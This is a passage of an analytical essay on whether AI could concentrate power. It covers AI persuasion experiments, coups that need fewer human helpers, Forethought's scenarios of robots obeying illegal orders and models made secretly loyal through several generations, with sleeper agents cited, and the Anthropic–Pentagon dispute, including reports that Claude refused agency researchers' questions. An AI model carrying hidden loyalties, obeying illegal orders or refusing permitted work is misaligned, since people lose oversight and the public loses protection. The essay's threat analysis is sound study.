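A share p of the public supports policy 1, and the rest support policy 0. Each year the elite finds out which policy it wants, and the probability that it wants policy 1 is π. Getting that policy is worth H to the elite, but requires support from at least half of the public. Before the decision, the elite can shift support for policy 1 from p to p′ at a cost of c(p′ − p). This cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

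The elite has a reason not to want everyone to agree with it, because it doesn't know what it will want next year. A government that has convinced 90% of voters that a neighbouring country is a trusted friend will struggle if it later wants a trade war with that country. If opinion is instead close to an even split, a small push in either direction produces a majority.

Suppose there are two years, and the elite gains 100 in each year it gets its way. Shifting public opinion by d percentage points costs 0.25d². This year the elite wants policy 1, which 80% of the public already supports. Next year it is equally likely to want policy 1 or policy 0. If it does nothing now, it gains 100 this year and another 100 next year if it still wants policy 1. If it wants policy 0 instead, it gives up, because lowering support by 30 points, to 50%, would cost 225. Doing nothing is therefore worth 150 on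 average. Lowering support to 70% this year would cost 25, and a reversal next year would still cost 100, as much as the elite would gain from it. That option is worth 125 on average, so the elite leaves opinion alone.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 0.05d². If the elite does nothing this year, its average total is 177.5, since it could afford to pay 45 for a 30-point shift next year. It does better by lowering support for its own policy to 70% now, which costs 5. A later reversal would then cost only 20, and the average total rises to 185. The elite spends money to make its current policy less popular because two small shifts cost less than one big one. If every point cost the same, it would wait until it knew which policy it wanted before shifting opinion. Over a longer period, the elite keeps moving opinion towards an even split, and Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion makes it move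 at least as far at each step.

The calculation changes if an opposing elite takes over next year and always wants whichever policy the first elite doesn't. If opinion is close to an even split, the rival can reverse the majority cheaply, and the first elite gets nothing. The first elite may do better to push opinion so far in one direction that reversing it would cost the rival more than 100. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". If moving opinion by d percentage points costs 0.05d², a majority of about 95% is too expensive for the rival to reverse, and raising support to that level from 80% costs 11. The first elite then gains 100 this year and has an even chance of gaining another 100 next year, depending on whether it still wants the same policy.

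| Cost of shifting opinion by d points | One elite, starting at 80% support | Two rivals, starting at 80% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25d² | Leaves it at 80% | Leaves it at 80%, which the rival can't afford to reverse |
| 0.05d² | Lowers it to 70% | Raises it to about 95% |
| 0.03d² | Lowers it to 70% | Leaves it at 80%, since the rival can afford to reverse any majority |

When rival elites compete to shape public opinion, cheaper persuasion can entrench an opinion, until persuasion is cheap enough to reverse even a unanimous one. Neither rival can then entrench any opinion, and in Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, both move the public towards an even split.

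The model is very simple. Polarization in it means that opinion is evenly divided, not that people hate each other. Only the elite in office can persuade anyone, and the public never becomes suspicious. Kunievsky also doesn't estimate c, the cost on which the model's results depend, but recent experiments give some idea of it.

### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people unusually good at changing minds. Across four experiments, they studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

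Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat about another topic did, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI moved it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of research. After 43 of them spent another eight hours studying the AI that beat them, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

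AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The more factual claims a conversation contained, the more people's views shifted, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. People in these experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, so they would have had trouble telling persuasion from manipulation.

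AI also changed what people did with their money. In one experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

But most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Earlier experiments, described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), found that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Someone who wanted to maintain a majority would have to keep having these conversations.

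### The price of a changed mind

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used a normal chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

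Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. The subject may also not come up often when people ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets.

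Campaigns have also had difficulty getting voters to engage with AI chatbots. One that used them to text voters in the 2026 midterms got replies from only 1.7%, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes these figures from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

To estimate the price per changed mind, suppose a campaign texts a million voters at an invented price of 2 cents each, and the AI's own costs are negligible. About 17,000 people reply, and at most 3,400 have a long conversation. If all 3,400 do and a fifth of them change sides, the campaign wins over about 700 people at just under $30 each. If their new views fade as fast as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 100 people still hold them ten months later, at a cost of around $200 each.

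Neither price is high for a rich campaign, but the campaign has moved only 0.07% of the voters it contacted. Spending ten times as much wouldn't move ten times as many, because the campaign has run out of people who want to talk. This is a good reason to believe Kunievsky's assumption that the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. AI has made it very cheap to persuade people who are willing to talk, but it has done much less to reduce the cost of reaching everyone else.

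Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that, counting the difficulty of reaching people as well as persuading them, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also estimated that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. AI models have since improved, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports experiments with 19,145 people, that the newest models beat standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. More persuasive models lower the cost of persuading each voter, but they don't make people more likely to answer a text message in the first place.

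Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments and found almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races. This is limited evidence that AI fails to persuade, since Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a video that AI helped to make is very different from a conversation with an AI. Covert foreign campaigns are a better test because their operators have fewer scruples. None of the first five that OpenAI documented reached much of a real audience, and some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

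*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science paper from May 2026, argues that most people will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. It predicts that AI will matter more in two other ways: groups with few resources will find it easier to monitor people and produce content, and governments that control the development of AI may build their preferred version of events into it.

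Changing someone's mind can be expensive even when each message is cheap to send. This is a major difference from surveillance, because a camera works whether or not anyone pays attention to it.

### Owners of the chatbot

The main exception is an organisation that already has people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot, or a government that controls one, doesn't have to send anyone a text message. If 50 million voters used the chatbot and it moved opinion on some policy by the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found, half a million people would change their minds at almost no cost. This could decide a close referendum, although it would hardly produce the 30-point shifts in the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the best models, such an owner could gain influence by deciding which positions those models argue for.

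*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. A simple label did little. A chatbot's owner would therefore have good reason to hide any attempt at persuasion, and would have to hide it from its own engineers and outside researchers as well as from users.

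A government that bans foreign chatbots and censors the press has less to hide. Its citizens might hear the same account of events from every source for years, and an eight-week experiment can't measure the effect. But the government would be relying mainly on its power to exclude other sources, which many autocracies had long before AI.

### Watching the powerful

Citizens can use some of the same tools. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT around the midterms. About a week after the vote, 167 volunteers in five states with close Senate races used a browser extension to ask ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of them on and twice with it off. AI models from two companies then scored every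 answer for partisan slant.

With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards each volunteer's own party, but not by enough to rule out chance. ChatGPT had also become more likely to name a candidate. When volunteers described their priorities and asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election. An audit like this could catch a company deliberately tilting its answers, and AI makes it affordable because nobody has to be paid to read thousands of replies.

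In the *AI-tocracy* study, Beraja and colleagues used AI to examine a powerful state from the outside. They labelled 13,000 software products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by purpose and intended customer. This helped them trace how a one-party government's spending on surveillance had shaped an industry of 7,837 companies. Journalists could similarly use newer models to go through procurement records, court filings or politicians' declarations of interests. Small organisations would gain the most, since large newspapers and law firms could already pay people to read documents.

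But the powerful can often decide what information about themselves others can read. Beraja and colleagues relied on contracts published by China's finance ministry, which could stop publishing them. OpenAI could block the Princeton researchers' browser extension. Ordinary people find it much harder to withhold information about themselves, since a phone sends its location to the network several times a minute while it has a signal.

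Citizens also need others to act on what they discover. Evidence of a crooked contract achieves little unless an editor prints it and a court or the voters punish those responsible. Police who identify a protest organiser, by contrast, need only a few officers willing to make the arrest.

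## Taking control with few helpers

A few willing officers can arrest a protest organiser, but seizing a government has always required the help of far more people. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor of Germany. The army's commanders wouldn't fight the rebels, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank wouldn't give him money. A general strike cut off the city's gas, water and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days.

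Premise 5 is that AI makes control easier to seize as well as to keep. Automated power stations would have kept running when Berlin's workers went on strike against Kapp, and software could have done the work of the civil servants who ignored him. He would still have needed control of those systems, so this part of the argument depends on whose orders the AI follows.

### What each helper costs

People who refuse to help a plot deprive it of their work and may also warn others. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals had shown the country that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

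The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person a plotter approaches has a 2% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that all n of them keep quiet is 0.98 to the power n. Helpers also want a reward that offsets the risk of punishment. If the plot succeeds with probability s, and a helper would lose the equivalent of $1 million if it failed, the reward must be at least $1 million × (1 − s)/s. The table assumes that only exposure can defeat the plot.

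| Helpers | Chance that nobody reports the plot | Reward each helper needs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | $270,000 | $3.3 million |
| 100 | 13% | $6.5 million | $654 million |
| 500 | 0.004% | $24 billion | $12 trillion |

A plot with 100 helpers costs about 200 times as much as one with 12, because each extra helper increases the risk to all the others. An AI workforce that let 12 people do the work of 500 would make an otherwise impossible plot cheap.

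More than 200 coups have succeeded since 1950, partly because plotters don't tell most of the soldiers what they are doing. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, some soldiers said their officers had told them it was an exercise. People also join coups they dislike if they expect them to succeed. But soldiers whose officers have lied to them may work out what is happening when they see the crowd, and can then lay down their weapons.

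### Three ways to avoid asking

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how AI could remove this check. It is about AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Neither existed when they wrote it. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely.

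The first is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody had designed them for a coup.

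The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company who had already replaced the engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build the generation after that, and an army might eventually buy a model with the same loyalty. Nobody in the army could refuse to take part, because nobody would know about the plot. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. This makes hidden loyalty plausible, but keeping it intact through several generations of models and an army's own tests is much harder. It would also be hard to insert while human engineers still worked on the models, because they could notice.

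The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain. A few people who kept such a workforce to themselves could plan better than their opponents, break into other people's military systems or design weapons without a human engineer who might tell the press. They might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

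Different people could exploit these dangers. A president or general can openly demand loyal machines, while a company's leaders are better placed to hide a loyalty inside them. Exclusive access would help both kinds of leader and make either kind of loyalty easier to arrange. For example, a chief executive with the best research AI could hide a loyalty that outside inspectors lacked the tools to find.

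Dictators usually have to keep rewarding the generals and ministers who could overthrow them, but a ruler with loyal AI could replace even the close allies who helped in the coup. Anyone invited to join such a coup would therefore have a good reason to refuse, since the promised reward might not last. This partly restores the old check, people's power to refuse, for as long as the plot needs any human help.

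### A supplier that refused

A government would need help from AI companies, among others, and in 2026 one of these companies refused. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

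Anthropic argued that AI models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions created uncertainty and could disable military systems during an operation, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported.

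The department had some reason to worry. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems.

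The government could have bought AI from another supplier. Instead, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with the company. In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

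Two courts have reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She thought that a government that really feared sabotage wouldn't have tried to force the company to supply it, or kept discussing the use of its newer Mythos model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second declaration by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm.

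The broader measures remain blocked, but the department can still make its contractors remove Claude from work they do for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

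### Who can say no?

The dispute suggests that an AI company can refuse to take part in something but usually can't prevent it. Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from whichever company it liked. If another supplier agrees to the same terms, the first company's refusal draws attention and causes delay, much as the attorney general's did in 1973. The delay could matter, since the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. But a company can't withdraw an open-weight model that a government already runs on its own machines.

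Anthropic's executives said the blacklisting that followed its refusal could cost the company billions of dollars. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials argued in a brief supporting a rehearing that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the department disliked could get it blacklisted. A company with less money and fewer lawyers might have given in before any judge heard the case.

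The most important part of the appeals court's reasoning may be how it treated refusals by the model itself. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. An army has good reason to worry about a system that might stop working during a battle. But armies have always relied on people who might refuse orders, and the law expects soldiers to disobey plainly illegal ones. If governments treat every possible refusal as a defect and buy only models that won't refuse, they could, for ordinary reasons, remove the check that human refusal has provided.

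The case is a limited test of premise 5, because nobody was planning a coup and a coup would not be a "lawful use" under the department's own wording. But a contract that forbids illegal use doesn't stop a machine from following an illegal order. It gives the supplier grounds to complain afterwards, and by then there may be no independent court to hear the complaint.

### Estimates of the danger

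*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. The 8% therefore presumably excludes alliances with a head of government.

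The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gives superintelligence this century a 60% chance, and reliable obedience a 50% chance if it comes, would multiply 23% by 0.3 to get about 7%. They would then add something for the chance that a few people take control without superintelligence, or with AI that is only fairly reliable.

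These numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus combined overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges for the results. Breaking a forecast into steps helps other people see where they disagree, but it doesn't supply evidence about the steps, and it can magnify small errors. If a route needs four things to happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the route has a 6% chance. At 60% each, the chance is 13%, and nobody can reliably tell 50% from 60% for events like these.

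In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their ratings (the Delphi method). They placed power centralization among the five most severe risks for the following five years, and gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it.

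That figure isn't comparable with the 23%. The panel's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A badly run monopoly could cost $100 billion without giving anyone control of the future. Some experts may have had that kind of harm in mind, and others a dictatorship. The survey's category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

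The experts may also have been too pessimistic overall. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no extra precautions are taken. If these were separate events, the world should expect about two AI catastrophes by 2030. The categories overlap, so one disaster could count several times, but this still seems high. According to the study, its percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it offers only weak support for any particular probability.

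### What stands in a plotter's way

Rivals are the most obvious obstacle. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another in capabilities. If a company attacked its government today, the government could buy AI almost as good from a competitor. Cotra worries that this balance might not survive an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and a lead of a few months matters much more.

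Rivals also have to prefer resisting to making a deal. A president and the head of an AI company could each block the other, but both might do better by sharing control. Such an alliance is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, and it could have fewer than 25 members. Competition between elites protects everyone else only if at least one powerful group stays outside the alliance and has something to lose from it.

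Governments are still far stronger than companies. They can arrest executives, cut off a data centre's electricity or, as happened to Anthropic, try to drive away a company's customers. Anthropic's main defence was the courts, whose orders other parts of the government have to obey. The greater strength of governments makes it less likely that a company will seize power, but it gives no protection against a head of government who already commands the police and the army.

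A plotter also has to trust the AI, and Hadshar noted that distrust could deter a coup. AI might appear loyal while secretly having other aims, and a plotter can't test its loyalty by rehearsing a coup. A president would also have to wonder whether the company that built the robots had secretly made them loyal to itself. Better alignment would ease some of these fears, so progress that makes AI safer in other ways could also make it more useful to a plotter. The 23% estimate excludes much of this obstacle because it assumes that AI does what its controllers intend.

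Even a successful seizure may capture only one institution. In February 1981 about 200 armed Civil Guards took over the lower house of Spain's parliament, with most of the country's leading politicians inside. King Juan Carlos ordered the army's regional commanders to stay loyal and condemned the coup on television. The rebels did not gain control of the army, and they surrendered the next day.

Controlling a society takes even more than that, because somebody has to collect taxes, run hospitals and keep food moving. How much of an obstacle this is depends on which work AI takes over first. If the army were automated before the power stations, engineers could still strike, as they did in Berlin, though they would face armed robots. If power stations and tax offices were automated first, strikes would lose much of their force, but the ruler would still depend on soldiers, who could refuse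 to fire on a crowd.

No country produces more than a quarter of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, so a group that took complete control of the United States would still not control most of the world's economy. Forethought replies that very fast progress in AI might let the leading country dominate all the others, in which case a coup there could eventually decide who ruled everywhere. The coup would have to succeed, and the country would then need a lead large enough to overpower nuclear-armed states.

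An established autocrat already commands the army and the police, and so doesn't have to recruit anyone for a coup. The ruler could use AI to replace reluctant officers a few at a time, through purchases that look like ordinary modernisation, without giving any of them an order drastic enough to refuse.

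## Whether the powerful would keep or share

An autocrat whose machines had replaced every officer and worker would no longer need to keep anyone happy, so everyone else's life would depend on what the autocrat wanted. Premise 6 is that people this secure would keep their money and control rather than share them. The evidence is stronger for control than for money.

### How cheap generosity could become

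One per cent of a $10 trillion fortune would be enough to give each of the world's 8 billion people $12.50. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to 80,000 Hours, and for them that would be at least four days' income. If AI made the fortune a thousand times larger, 1% would give each person $12,500, more than eleven years' income for the same 800 million. An owner whose fortune grew by a few per cent a year could give away 1% every year and still get richer.

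The larger fortune would be around 20 times the world's total wealth today, so this assumes enormous economic growth. The money would also buy less if the owners' machines had driven up the price of land and energy.

The owner would hardly miss the money they gave away, because each further dollar adds less to a person's life than the one before. Economists often assume that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to wellbeing. On that assumption, an extra dollar is worth ten billion times as much to a stranger with $1,000 as to an owner with $10 trillion. Suppose everyone else has $1,000, and the owner cares about each stranger a trillionth as much as about themselves. The owner then gives nothing, because a benefit ten billion times as large doesn't make up for caring a trillionth as much. If the owner has $10 quadrillion instead, a dollar is worth ten trillion times as much to the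 stranger. The owner then keeps giving until everybody has about $10,000, which takes 0.7% of the fortune.

Growing wealth could make an owner who cares only slightly about other people fairly generous, even if their values stay the same. Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth suggests that getting richer would have no effect on an owner who doesn't care about others at all.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander argues, half jokingly, that even if a few oligarchs end up with everything, their giving could leave everyone else rich. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander writes that your worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". Alexander thinks such an oligarchy is unlikely.

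Rulers might also become less brutal. Autocrats torture dissidents and censor newspapers partly because they fear losing power. As 80,000 Hours points out, a ruler who could never lose power would have no practical reason to do either, although spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

### Reasons to keep everything

People want some things largely because others can't have them. Alexander expects that land on Earth and objects from before the AI boom would become prestige goods, since nobody could make more of them. If two owners with $10 trillion each want the same Greek island and one has given away 1%, the other can outbid them by up to $100 billion. If both have given away 1%, neither has an advantage. Owners who care about their rank might therefore accept a tax on all of them while refusing to give anything voluntarily. Giving can also raise an owner's status, but only while the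 people whose opinion they value admire generosity.

Other aims have no natural limit. An owner who wants to spread a religion to as many star systems as possible may value the billionth as much as the first. Giving away 1% of the fortune then means achieving 1% less of the aim, however large the fortune. Such an owner needn't be selfish. Someone who hopes to create as many happy lives as possible in the distant future might refuse to help people now because the same resources could support far more people later. Idealists might therefore be harder to persuade to share than owners who only want to enjoy themselves.

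Generous owners may also lose ground to others, since those who reinvest the most end up with most of the wealth.

Whether the powerful would share also depends on what kind of people reach the top. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power by force probably have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to break their promises once nobody could punish them. It also considers the more hopeful possibility that someone would reluctantly take power to stop a reckless race to build AI, but doesn't find it very convincing. The route to power probably affects who ends up with it, since a coup selects for people willing to have others killed and starting a successful company mostly doesn't.

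Sharing would be more likely with many owners than with one. If a single person owns everything, everyone else depends on that person's character. Suppose instead that 100 people own everything and each has a 10% chance of being generous. If their characters were independent, the chance that none was generous would be 0.9 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000. They wouldn't be fully independent, because people who get rich in the same industry tend to have similar attitudes. Still, an oligarchy is more likely than a dictatorship to include somebody who feeds the poor, provided the other owners allow it.

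### What the very rich have given

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, is the closest thing to a test of such promises. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* found that of the 22 American signers who had died, 8 had kept the promise, although some estates were still unsettled. Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, only John and Laura Arnold had already given away half.

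The institute campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, and its second finding is too harsh because living signers still have time to give. But many of them are moving further from the target of giving away half their wealth. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires held a combined $908 billion, up 166% since 2010 after inflation. They needed to give away another $367 billion to reach the target.

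By the standard of the cheap generosity argument, though, this record is fairly good. The original signers have given about $206 billion. That is somewhat less than a fifth of the combined total of their giving and the wealth of those who are still billionaires, which is far short of half but many times the 1% in the example. George Soros never signed the pledge and has given away 76% of his wealth, while Buffett has given 30%, or more than $60 billion, by Forbes's count in Fortune (2026). Others give much less. Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, under 0.3% of his stake, and had spent about a quarter of the $10 billion he pledged to his Earth Fund, according to *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026).

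Donors mostly keep control of where the money goes. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that 80% of the original signers' gifts went to private foundations, which donors or their families often run. The median foundation paid out 9.2% of its assets in 2023, so some of the money will take years to reach people who need it.

Donors can also change their minds. Buffett gave $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, then redirected the rest of his fortune to charities run by his family (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). He had made a "lifetime" pledge to the foundation (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*). The total going to charity may not fall, but people counting on the foundation's programmes had no say in the decision.

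Billionaires' attitudes to giving are also changing. More than a hundred signed the Giving Pledge in its first five years, but only a few dozen in the last five. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw, and Larry Ellison of Oracle has amended his promise to fund his own research institute and profit-making ventures (Shibu, 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*). The economist Tyler Cowen welcomes the pledge's decline in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* (2026). Some billionaires believe they do more good by building companies than by giving to charity, and they may sometimes be right. But many heirs are pressing their parents to give faster (Fore, 2026, *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge*). Attitudes among the rich have shifted so much in 15 years that today's generosity is weak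 evidence of how owners who might hold power for centuries would behave.

OpenAI has already withdrawn one large promise to share its profits. It originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit parent. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, because most of the gains from a vast boom would have gone to the public. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 and left the nonprofit with roughly a quarter of the company. That stake is still worth a great deal, but the nonprofit would have received far more under the original deal if AI made its owners extremely rich.

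### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing shows how people can give away money and keep control. Its seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, the pledged shares would be worth $112 billion, or $14 for each person in the world. But Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders haven't settled who will get the money or when. The founders also face restrictions on selling for up to a year, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep their pledges.

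Anthropic's seven founders control its shareholder votes through a single special share, which belongs to a company they own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Founders keep their say as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when Anthropic went public (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

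| | Founders' share of the company | Votes from the special share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any gifts | about 10% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | about 2% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | about 0.2% | 50.1% |

A founder can also control the votes of some donated shares. Amodei has the permanent right to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes), according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that may support nonprofits or pay people directly. The company owns the fund, whose shares don't normally carry votes.

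There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that it may put that mission ahead of investors' returns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Ordinary shareholders might push it to release a dangerous model sooner. The special share also removes a reason for the founders not to give away their other shares, since they can do so without losing control. Elon Musk, by contrast, has over 80% of the votes at SpaceX and about 42% of the rights to the company's cash, according to *The governance of dual class firms* (2026). His votes come with his shares, so giving most of those shares away would normally mean giving up control.

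Anthropic's founders share control with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose power has no expiry date. The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain at the company. The trust could be a real check, but outsiders can't easily judge how strong it is. Its governing agreement wasn't public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the trust in early October, and loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

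Anthropic is only one company, and its founders have promised more than most billionaires. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". If people with these views still arrange to keep control while giving away most of their money, less idealistic owners seem unlikely to give up control. The case therefore supports premise 6 as a claim about control but counts against it as a claim about money. However, majority control of a company that has to obey the law gives far less power than unchecked control of a country, and people with that much power might behave quite differently.

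### Living on an allowance

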